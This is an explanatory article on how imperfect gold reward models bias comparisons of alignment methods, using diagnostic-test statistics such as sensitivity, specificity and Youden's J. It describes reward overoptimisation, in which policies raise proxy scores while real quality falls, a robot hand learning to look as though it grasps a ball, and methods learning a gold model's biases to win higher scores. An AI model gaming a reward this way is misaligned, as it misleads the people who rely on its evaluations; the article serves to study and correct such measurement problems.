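# Judging alignment methods when the gold reward model is itself imperfect

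## How a gold reward model is used to compare alignment methods

A language model that predicts text well does not always answer the way people would like, so developers add a stage of training based on human judgement. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset. A preference-learning algorithm (a method, for short) uses these comparisons to train or steer a language model. The resulting model is called the policy.

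Anyone who proposes a new alignment method has to show that its policies are better than those of existing methods. Asking people to judge is slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use one large model, the gold model, to label the training data and later score the results. The true preference, meaning the human judgement that the experiment is ultimately about, then plays no part in the experiment. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older one that makes mistakes.

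### Learning from comparisons

Most methods assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people choose one response over the other. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ with rewards $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$,

$$\Pr(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

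Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every response's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards.

A reward model scores responses to predict preferences. It is typically a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, trained to score the winning responses in the dataset above the losing ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. It also notes that the Bradley-Terry model is useful because it provides a simple training objective, but should not be expected to capture every reason why preferences vary.

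Three methods come up often. One is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and PPO makes many small changes to the policy that raise the expected score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that developers using PPO on language models subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy from moving far from where it started.

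DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the stored comparisons, raising the probability of each winning response relative to the losing one, with both measured against a frozen copy of the original policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that a policy trained this way can also judge two responses, ranking higher the one that has gained more probability relative to the frozen copy.

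### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The gold-model design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, wanted to measure overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising under the reward model it trains against while its real quality falls. Fitting curves to this effect takes a great many measurements, far more than they could afford to collect from people. So they built a version of the problem with no people in it:

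1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT models, and defined its scores to be the truth. This was the gold model.
2. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always won, however narrow the gap.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons; the authors kept the other 10,000 for validation. These smaller models are the proxies. They learned only which response had won, and never the gold score itself.
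4. The authors optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or PPO. In the main runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.
5. The gold model scored the responses at many points along the way. The authors shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The gold model, the proxies and the policies all belonged to the GPT-3 family.

To plot the results, they measured how hard they had optimised using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the initial one. This is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities become more different. Their distance $d$ is the square root of the divergence. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence from a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, instead of estimating it. The formula gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical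 guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) later proved that this expression is an upper bound on the divergence, so the best-of-n distances in such plots may be somewhat too large.

Two short formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. When both constants are positive, each curve rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at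 which the maximum occurs.) At twice the peak distance the gain is back to zero, so the optimised responses score no higher under the gold model than the starting policy's responses. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and takes longer to fall, reaching zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, still held when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, which is a fairly demanding check. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin and, according to the paper, probably fails near it.

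Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to a change in the responses. Optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the proxy's training data, where the features the proxy rewards no longer indicate quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Simple random noise in the proxy score cannot fully explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, choosing responses by proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still keep rising. With equal variance in the noise and the gold score, half of any gain in proxy score would be real.

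As the proxy grew, $\beta$ shrank smoothly in both formulas, so overoptimisation set in later and did less harm. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

The experiment also included a small comparison of methods, whose result depended heavily on the choice of axis. Measured by KL divergence, PPO looked wasteful because it had to move the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimisation across methods. They did not have similar doubts about the gold score, because it is true by definition within the experiment.

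A sample in the paper's appendix gives some reason to doubt the gold scores. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n returned the standard answer, "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes as a structural vulnerability, which is wrong but got a higher gold score of 0.55. This is only one question, and according to the paper, individual questions are much noisier than the averages.

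Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it captures only the mismatch between a proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Human labellers can pick a response that only appears to match their intent. In an earlier experiment, for example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it were grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another. A proxy may well resemble a gold model from the same family more closely than it resembles a person, and mistakes the two models share do not lower the gold score.

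### From measuring overoptimisation to ranking methods

Other researchers soon used this design to compare methods. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it with openly available models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They tested whether optimising against a group of five proxies, and scoring cautiously where the five disagree, works better than using a single proxy. Because human annotators often disagree, they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random in half of their experiments. With best-of-n, the groups improved the final score from the gold model by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

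Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this design to compare two families of methods whose relative merits were disputed. Offline methods such as DPO learn from a fixed set of comparisons, while online methods have the policy write new responses during training and use a proxy to evaluate them. The team trained a gold model with 11 billion parameters, relabelled four public datasets with it, and used the same labels for both families. They trained every policy with IPO, an objective related to DPO, and varied only where the responses came from. The online policies reached higher peak performance on all four datasets. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) had already used a gold model of the same size to compare variants of offline training.

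Instead of an average score, these two studies report a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a baseline's. A judge is any human or model that decides which of two responses is better, so the gold model is one possible judge. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the choice between the two measures hardly matters, because the average reward is then the log-odds of winning plus a constant, according to *Preference learning made easy* (2025). Real preferences need not follow Bradley-Terry, and when they don't, the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

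Researchers still use this design, with bigger models. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) trains an "oracle" reward model on a full preference dataset, then uses it to score responses from methods given only a tenth of that data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the one used in 2022, to label up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

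### The same problem in a hospital laboratory

Doctors in northern Australia worry about sore throats more than most. Group A streptococcus, a bacterium that infects the throat, can set off rheumatic fever, which damages the heart, and the disease is common in the region's Aboriginal communities. The traditional test is to grow the bacteria from a throat swab, which takes up to two days. A newer test looks for a gene of the bacterium and takes about 25 minutes. Ralph, Holt and colleagues (2019), in *Potential for Molecular Testing for Group A Streptococcus to Improve Diagnosis*, ran both on 145 swabs from a hospital in Darwin:

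| | Culture positive | Culture negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular test positive | 24 | 25 | 49 |
| Molecular test negative | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Total | 24 | 121 | 145 |

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for this type of study, defines the standard medical terms. The index test is the test under evaluation, here the molecular one. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, here culture. Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the condition who test positive on the index test, and specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. The guideline reserves the term "gold standard" for a reference standard that makes no errors. By that usage, the gold model in an alignment experiment should be called a reference standard, because it does make errors.

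If the culture results are taken as correct, the molecular test detected all 24 infections, a sensitivity of 100%, and cleared 96 of the 121 uninfected patients, a specificity of 79.3%. By that standard, the new test gives a false positive for about one in five uninfected patients.

Ralph and colleagues then reviewed the 25 false alarms. Thirteen came from patients whose diagnosis, usually a throat infection, made a real streptococcal infection plausible. Six more came from patients with rheumatic fever or scarlet fever and blood results pointing to a recent infection, so the test may have picked up leftover DNA. Two swabs contained related bacteria that may have confused the test, and four cases remained uncertain or looked like real errors. If the first thirteen were true infections that culture missed, specificity rises to 96 out of 108, or 89%. This figure is only an illustration, because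 the team did not look as hard at the swabs on which the two tests agreed. But it suggests that a good part of the new test's apparent error was due to errors in the old one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of ways to handle the problem, calls this distortion "reference standard bias".

Gao and colleagues do not draw this parallel themselves. In it, the alignment method corresponds to the molecular test, because it is the thing being evaluated, and the gold model corresponds to culture. But a molecular test classifies each patient, and its result can agree or disagree with culture, whereas a policy only writes a response for the gold model to judge. For win rates it is therefore more useful to ask about the gold model's own sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the "condition" is that people would truly prefer the policy's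 response to the baseline's. The gold model's sensitivity is then the share of prompts meeting this condition on which it scores the policy's response higher, and its specificity is the share of the remaining prompts on which it scores the baseline's response higher. The reported win rate corresponds to the proportion of patients who test positive, which equals the proportion who are ill only if the test makes no errors or produces as many false positives as false negatives.

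In Darwin, the researchers could check the patients' records for signs that culture had been wrong. An experiment that takes all its labels and scores from one gold model has no such records, because nobody has read the responses and said which they prefer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose training pairs for DPO, cautions that conclusions about alignment quality can change with the judge. Suppose one method wins 62% of prompts under the gold model and a rival wins 58%. People might prefer the first method's responses, or those responses might contain more of what this gold model overrates. The percentages would be the same in either case, so on their own they can't show which method is better.

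## What an imperfect reference does to a score

Researchers use a gold model to score both reward models and policies. They score a reward model by how often it picks the same response from a pair as the gold model does, and a policy by its win rate as computed with the gold model. Medicine has a formula for each case, but the two formulas are used to answer different questions and need different assumptions.

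| In medicine | Scoring a reward model | Scoring a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A pair of responses | A prompt, with the policy's response and the baseline's |
| Condition | People truly prefer response A to response B | People truly prefer the policy's response |
| Index test | The reward model | None |
| Role of the gold model | Reference standard | The only test |
| Prevalence | Share of pairs in which A is better | The policy's true win rate |
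| What researchers want to know | The reward model's accuracy | The prevalence itself |

When researchers score a reward model, they check it against the gold model, as a newer test was checked against throat culture in Darwin. When they score a policy, they use the gold model the way a health department uses a screening test, to estimate how common a condition is rather than to check another test.

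*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of the policies trained with them. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

The gold model's errors don't matter if the gold model is itself the target. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers write that they care more about the gold reward than about actual human preferences, because their set-up is synthetic. That position is consistent if the question is how well a method maximises whatever produced its labels. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) is closer to the usual situation. Its gold model replaces human experts in both labelling and evaluation, although the researchers acknowledge that it is not the real ground truth. The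 gold model's errors matter when someone reads such a result as a claim about what people prefer.

### A test scored against a flawed reference

One study of a brain scan for dementia with Lewy bodies used clinical diagnostic criteria as its reference standard. Earlier validation work had put the sensitivity of those criteria at 83% and their specificity at 95%. The reference missed about one case in six, and nobody knew how accurate the scan was. Prompted by this case, *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) works out what such a study actually measures.

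What it measures is apparent sensitivity, the share of patients positive on the reference who are also positive on the index test. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and $Se_I$ and $Sp_I$ the true values for the index test. The derivation has three steps:

1. The patients whom the reference labels positive are a mixture. A fraction $\pi\,Se_R$ of the whole sample is ill and correctly labelled, and a fraction $(1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)$ is healthy and wrongly labelled.
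2. The index test is positive for a share $Se_I$ of the ill patients in this mixture, and for a share $1-Sp_I$ of the healthy ones.
3. Dividing the patients positive on both tests by all those positive on the reference gives

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = \frac{\pi\,Se_R\,Se_I + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp_I)}{\pi\,Se_R + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_R)}$$

The same reasoning for patients negative on the reference gives

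$$\text{apparent specificity} = \frac{\pi(1-Se_R)(1-Se_I) + (1-\pi)\,Sp_R\,Sp_I}{\pi(1-Se_R) + (1-\pi)\,Sp_R}$$

Step 2 applies the index test's ordinary sensitivity to the ill patients whom the reference caught, which assumes that they are no easier to detect than those the reference missed. This assumption is called conditional independence. It means that once we know whether a patient is ill, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. The two tests may still agree often, because both respond to the same disease, but they can't tend to be wrong about the same patients.

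Habibzadeh (2022), in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, gives an example with 600 people, of whom 120 are ill and 480 are healthy. The reference has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The new test has a higher true sensitivity, 95%, but a lower true specificity, 80%. The reference labels 150 people positive, of whom 102 are ill and 48 are healthy. The new test is positive for about 97 of the 102 and about 10 of the 48, so its apparent sensitivity is 107 out of 150, or 71%. A similar calculation gives an apparent specificity of 77%. Most of the 24-point loss in sensitivity comes from healthy people whom the reference labels positive and the new test correctly calls negative.

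Apparent sensitivity is thus a weighted average of the test's positive rates among ill and healthy people. Any useful test has a higher positive rate among the ill, so including healthy people lowers the average. Under conditional independence, an imperfect reference never makes a useful test look better than it is. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021) warns that ignoring the reference's errors can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates, but an overestimate requires the test and the reference to share errors.

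The size of the loss depends on how common the disease is. If only 5% of Habibzadeh's 600 people were ill, the same new test would have an apparent sensitivity of 43%, because most people the reference labelled ill would be healthy. At a prevalence of 50%, it would be 87%. Textbooks recommend sensitivity and specificity partly because these measures don't depend on prevalence. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) shows that this advantage disappears when the reference makes mistakes. Foody works on satellite mapping, where experts usually assign the reference labels by looking at images, and disagreement between experts can reach about 30%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same pattern in medicine when both the test and its reference depend on unreliable expert readings.

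### Why a perfect reward model would look mediocre

These medical papers aren't about reward models, but their formulas apply if each pair of responses is treated as a patient. The algebra is also simpler for a judge that ignores the order of the responses. Because the labels A and B are arbitrary, such a judge is equally accurate whichever response is better, so its sensitivity and specificity both equal its accuracy.

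Write $a$ for the reward model's true accuracy and $g$ for the gold model's. With only two responses to choose from, two judges agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Under conditional independence,

$$\text{agreement} = a\,g + (1-a)(1-g)$$

Suppose the gold model picks the truly preferred response in 79% of pairs. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement.

| Reward model | True accuracy | Agreement with the gold model |
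|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Very good, independent errors | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| As good as the gold model, independent errors | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact copy of the gold model | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The perfect reward model scores 0.79 because it disagrees with the gold model whenever the gold model is wrong. The copy scores 1.00 because it repeats all of the gold model's mistakes. A model that is as accurate as the copy, but whose errors are independent of the gold model's, scores only 0.67. A benchmark that ranked these models by agreement with the gold model would therefore put the copy first, 21 points ahead of the perfect model.

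The formula assumes that a reward model's errors are independent of the gold model's, so it doesn't apply to the copy. It does apply to the perfect model, which makes no errors. The formula gives a rough check on any reported agreement, provided we know how often the gold model agrees with people. If the gold model is better than chance, a reward model with independent errors can't agree with it more often than the gold model agrees with people. For example, if the gold model is right on 79% of pairs and a reward model matches it on 85%, the two must share errors.

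Real accuracies vary widely. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices on between 120 and 376 pairs in each of four domains, leaving out ties. The better one, a proprietary model, predicted the human winner in 87.5% of mathematics pairs, about 74% of coding and generic pairs and 71.5% of miscellaneous ones. The public model ranged from 70.8% in mathematics down to 57.3% in coding. If the public model served as the gold model for coding, a perfect reward model would score 57% and a coin toss 50%, leaving seven points for everything in between. (The human labels contain mistakes too, so these accuracies are themselves only apparent.)

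Medical regulators have long faced this problem. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, notes that a new test will agree poorly with a comparison method if the new test is better, or if it is inaccurate and the comparison method is fairly accurate. The guidance says there is "no statistical solution" for telling the two cases apart. When the comparison method isn't the best available way to establish the condition, the FDA asks manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. Asking people is still a better way to find out what they prefer than using a gold model, so a reward model's score against a gold model should also be called agreement.

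### When the index test and the reference share errors

Conditional independence requires that an ill person's chance of testing positive stays the same whether or not the reference has caught the illness. Sherwin considers this reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms, such as a laboratory method and an autopsy. Botella, Huang and Suero (2013), who study screening questionnaires in psychology, rely on the assumption in *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference* but call it debatable. A mild case may well be hard for both tests to detect, which would violate the assumption.

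A reward model and a gold model usually work by similar mechanisms. Gao and colleagues built both from the same model family and trained their proxy reward models on the gold model's labels. If the gold model consistently picks the more confident of two wrong answers, the proxy learns to do the same. A proxy that predicts held-out gold labels well has learned the gold model's mistakes along with its good judgement, and its score doesn't distinguish the two.

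Obradović and Ziegler (2026) constructed an example in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* that shows how far shared errors can mislead. Scaled to 1,000 patients, the reference is positive for 600 and negative for 400. The index test is positive for 480 of the 600 and negative for 388 of the 400, so its apparent sensitivity is 80% and its apparent specificity is 97%. The World Health Organization used these values as minimums for rapid COVID-19 tests, measured against a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. If the reference never gives a false positive but detects only 61% of cases, about 984 of the 1,000 patients are ill. The same results are then compatible with a worthless index test, one that is positive for 49.2% of both ill and healthy people. Such a test looks good because it is nearly always negative for the ill patients whom the reference missed.

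It is unusual for almost everyone in a population to be ill, but Obradović and Ziegler also re-examined an influential study of chest scans for COVID-19. The scans had an apparent sensitivity of 96.5% and an apparent specificity of only 25.6%, and the study recommended them as a main method of detection in epidemic areas. Even if the reference had a sensitivity of 90% and never gave a false positive, the data were consistent with the scans giving no information about who was infected.

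### A win rate as a prevalence

Most experiments with gold models are ultimately about policies, where the gold model's errors have a different effect. In Botella and colleagues' terms, the reported win rate is an observed prevalence, and the true win rate, which people's own preferences would give, is the actual prevalence.

Let $t$ be the true win rate and $p$ the win rate that the gold model reports. The reported wins come from two sources. On a share $t$ of prompts the policy's response really is better, and the gold model recognises this with probability $Se$. On the remaining $1-t$ it isn't better, but the gold model prefers it anyway with probability $1-Sp$. Adding the two gives

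$$p = t\,Se + (1-t)(1-Sp)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula from medicine to language models used as judges. Its examples include win rates on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. When the error rates are known, one can also invert the formula to estimate $t$.

Unlike the formula for apparent sensitivity, this one doesn't need conditional independence, because it involves only one test. It holds for any gold model and any policy, provided that $Se$ and $Sp$ are the gold model's sensitivity and specificity on that policy's comparisons. It applies only to win rates, because sensitivity and specificity are not defined for an average gold score, which is a number on the gold model's own scale.

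If a gold model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, a policy with a true win rate of 0.60 gets a measured win rate of $0.60 \times 0.8 + 0.40 \times 0.2 = 0.56$, and one with a true win rate of 0.55 gets 0.53. When the two error rates are equal, as here, they pull win rates towards one half, because the gold model mislabels more cases of the more common outcome.

Unequal error rates pull the score towards a value other than 50%. Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates any true rate below 0.75 and understates any rate above it. If a gold model had these error rates, a policy that people preferred on only 40% of prompts would get a reported win rate of 54%, and its developers would conclude that it had beaten the baseline. A specificity well below the sensitivity means that the gold model is biased towards the policy. For example,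 it might overrate long answers, and the policy might write longer ones than the baseline.

### Smaller gaps, and more prompts to see them

A ranking of methods depends on the gaps between win rates. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p = (1-Sp) + (Se+Sp-1)\,t$$

The quantity $Se+Sp-1$ is Youden's J, which is one for a perfect test and zero for a useless one. If the gold model has the same error rates on two policies, the term $1-Sp$ cancels when one subtracts their reported win rates, which leaves

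$$p_1 - p_2 = J\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the same relation for judges that assess one response at a time, for example to estimate how often a model breaks a safety rule. They describe the judge as a linear filter that scales true differences by J. They recommend choosing judges by J, or equivalently by the average of sensitivity and specificity, because ordinary accuracy can favour the wrong judge when the behaviour being judged is rare. In one of their cases, 8.3% of responses were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, while the other had an accuracy of 85% but a J of 0.61, so the second would have preserved more of any difference between models.

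In the example with error rates of 20%, J is 0.6, and a true gap of five points becomes a reported gap of three. The better policy still ranks first, as it does for any pair of policies when J is positive and the gold model's error rates are the same for both. At J = 0, every policy gets the same reported win rate regardless of quality. A negative J would reverse the ranking, but people would probably notice a gold model that did worse than chance.

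Equal errors still shrink the gap between policies, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The random variation in a win rate near one half hardly changes, so the number of prompts needed to detect a gap grows with one over the square of the gap. Going from five points to three therefore multiplies the number needed by about $(5/3)^2$, or 2.8. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team that tests each policy on its own sample needs about 1,500 prompts per policy with a perfect judge and about 4,300 with this gold model. The same square appears in the uncertainty formula of Lee and colleagues, which has J² in the denominator.

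The number of prompts needed rises quickly as the judge gets weaker. Suppose the sensitivity and specificity of the public reward model in *DualEval* both equaled its accuracy on coding, 57.3%. J would then be 0.146, and a true gap of five points would appear as about 0.7 points. The team would need about 47 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge. Running a gold model on tens of thousands of prompts may still be cheaper than paying people to read a few hundred, so this problem alone wouldn't be a strong argument against gold models.

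### Differential error

All of this holds only if the gold model has the same error rates for every method. When the rates differ between methods, the gold model has differential error. The win-rate formula then has different error rates for each method, so the term $1-Sp$ no longer cancels.

Suppose people prefer the responses of methods A and B to the baseline's equally often, on 55% of prompts. The gold model has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 on B's comparisons, so B's reported win rate is 0.53. Method A produces longer answers, which this gold model scores higher. It therefore counts more of A's real wins as wins (sensitivity 0.88), but also more of A's losses (specificity 0.72). A's reported win rate is $0.55 \times 0.88 + 0.45 \times 0.28 = 0.61$. The two methods are equally good but appear eight points apart, and a slightly worse method with A's style would still score higher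 than B.

You would not see the problem in the gold model's overall accuracy. The model is right on 80% of B's comparisons and 81% of A's, and J is 0.6 for both, but its mistakes now favour A.

Collot and colleagues assume equal error rates, and they warn that a judge's preference for its own outputs, or for those of related models, can distort the comparison under any measure of judge quality. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge behaves the same way on the data used to measure its errors and on the data it scores, and they list length, style and prompt type as reasons it might not. Their Chatbot Arena results suggest that the concern is real. They ranked six models by a judge's raw win rates in 100 random splits of the data and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. The two rankings matched exactly in 86 splits with GPT-4.1 as the judge and in none with Gemini-3-Flash.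 Chance can swap two models with similar win rates, but in a large enough sample, equal error rates with a positive J would not produce a consistently wrong order.

### Random noise and systematic preference

Researchers who worry that a gold model is too clean a substitute for people often add random errors to its labels. Coste and colleagues, for example, flipped a quarter of them. The practice predates gold models for language. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), which used an automatic "oracle" to label sequences of an agent's behaviour, calls adding noise an established way to make such experiments more realistic. Its methods got worse only gradually as noise increased, which gave the researchers some confidence that the methods would work with human labels.

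The effect of random flips on a win rate is easy to calculate. If an experimenter reverses each of the gold model's verdicts with probability $e$, J shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. Reversing a quarter of them halves it. In the example with error rates of 20%, J falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the true win rates of 0.60 and 0.55 appear as 0.53 and 0.515. The team needs about 11 times as many prompts as with a perfect judge, but with enough of them it will still find the right order, because the flips hit every method equally. (Coste and colleagues flipped only training labels. Noise there makes learning harder, while the gold model's scoring stays as it was.)

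A systematic bias, such as one toward long or confident answers, doesn't average out. According to the FDA guidance, adding subjects to a study does not reduce bias. With 1,000 prompts for each method, the false eight-point gap between A and B is about 3.6 standard errors wide, and a larger sample would make it look more certain. During training, a method can also learn the bias from the gold model, which then gives it a higher score. Random flips don't cause this problem because they have no pattern to learn.

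Adding noise therefore tests whether a method can cope with careless labelling. It doesn't test how the method handles labels that are consistently wrong in one direction, or show whether the final scores are unfairly biased towards that method. Foody makes a similar distinction for reference labels in general, between slips such as typing errors and systematic errors that come from the labellers' training or tools.

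Most gold models give a response the same score every time, so running the model again won't remove its errors. These errors do no more harm than random noise if they are unrelated to how the methods differ. For example, a gold model that misjudges chemistry questions will add noise to a comparison between two methods that handle chemistry in much the same way. But a gold model with the same overall accuracy, say 79%, will bias the comparison if it misjudges long answers and one of the methods makes answers longer.

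## How errors shared with the gold model can reverse a ranking

A method can learn some of the gold model's mistakes, so that their errors coincide more often than they would under conditional independence. Independent errors in the gold model only make a good reward model look worse than it is, but shared errors raise its score. A worse method can therefore rank above a better one if it shares more of the gold model's errors.

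### Adding shared errors to the formula

A reward model of accuracy $a$ and a gold model of accuracy $g$, with independent errors, are both right on a share $ag$ of the pairs. Let $c$ be the covariance of their errors, meaning the amount by which the true share exceeds $ag$. As long as the two accuracies stay fixed, every extra pair that both models get right goes along with an extra pair that both get wrong. The covariance therefore counts twice:

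$$\text{agreement} = a\,g + (1-a)(1-g) + 2c$$

Raising $c$ makes the reward model look better without making it more accurate. In the earlier example, where the reward model and the gold model are each right on 79% of pairs, they agree on 67% of pairs if their errors are independent and 83% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A perfect reward model would agree with the gold model on 79% of pairs, so the flawed one ranks above it once the correlation passes about 0.37.

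The medical formulas change in a similar way. The numerator of apparent sensitivity counts patients who are positive on both tests, so we add a covariance for the ill patients and another for the healthy ones. The denominator stays the same. In Habibzadeh's example, the new test's apparent sensitivity was 71%, mainly because it was negative for most of the 48 healthy people whom the reference had labelled ill. If some harmless substance instead triggered both tests, the new test could be positive for all 48. If it also detected all 102 ill people whom the reference detected, its apparent sensitivity would be 100% and its apparent specificity 87%, although its true sensitivity and specificity would still be 95% and 80%.

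### A worse method that ranks first

In a win rate, shared errors are a form of differential error, like the bias towards long answers described earlier. If a gold model overrates answers that sound certain, a method trained on its labels can learn that tone, and the gold model then overrates it again when scoring the policy. This raises the gold model's sensitivity on that policy's comparisons and lowers its specificity.

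Method A has learned this tone and method B hasn't. People prefer A's responses to the baseline's on 55% of prompts and B's on 60%. The gold model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on A's comparisons, and 0.8 for both on B's. Over 1,000 prompts this gives:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the policy's response | 550 | 600 |
| Of these, the gold model counts as wins | 495 | 480 |
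| People prefer the baseline's response | 450 | 400 |
| Of these, the gold model counts as wins | 135 | 80 |
| Reported win rate | 63% | 56% |

B is truly five points better, but the gold model puts A seven points ahead. Youden's J is 0.6 for both methods, so the reported gap splits neatly into two parts:

$$p_A - p_B = J\,(t_A - t_B) + (Sp_B - Sp_A) = -0.03 + 0.10 = 0.07$$

The true gap of five points shrinks to three, and A's extra false wins add ten points in the other direction. Anything over three points would have reversed the order. With a weaker gold model, where J is 0.3, a difference of just over one and a half points in the false-win rate would be enough to reverse it.

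### When shared errors cancel

A gold model can share many errors with both methods and still rank them correctly if it shares them about equally. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated the medical version of this problem, in which two diagnostic tests are compared using one imperfect reference. In realistic settings, they found fairly little bias in the difference between the tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other test's errors were not. Odds ratios did worse and were biased even when all the errors were uncorrelated.

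They also compared two blood tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, using microscopy of tissue samples as the reference. Assuming microscopy was error-free, they estimated the tests' specificities at 78.3% and 81.5%. With a latent class model, which treats the true disease status as unknown, the estimates were 91.0% and 94.1%. Both estimates rose by about 13 points, but the difference between them barely changed, from 3.2 points to 3.1.

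The agreement formula behaves similarly. If two reward models are both 79% accurate and each one's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the gold model's, both score 83% and their tie is reported correctly. If only one of them has correlated errors, it scores 83% and the other 67%, a false gap of 17 points. When comparing methods, the total number of errors in the gold model therefore matters less than how unequally the methods share them. Two variants of DPO trained on the same labels may well share them about equally. The risk is greater when one method resembles the gold model in a way that its rival doesn't.

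### When the reference contains the test

Medical researchers use the term incorporation bias when the result of the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. For example, a panel of doctors might decide who had a disease after reading each patient's full record, including the result of that test. When the test is wrong, the panel will tend to be wrong too.

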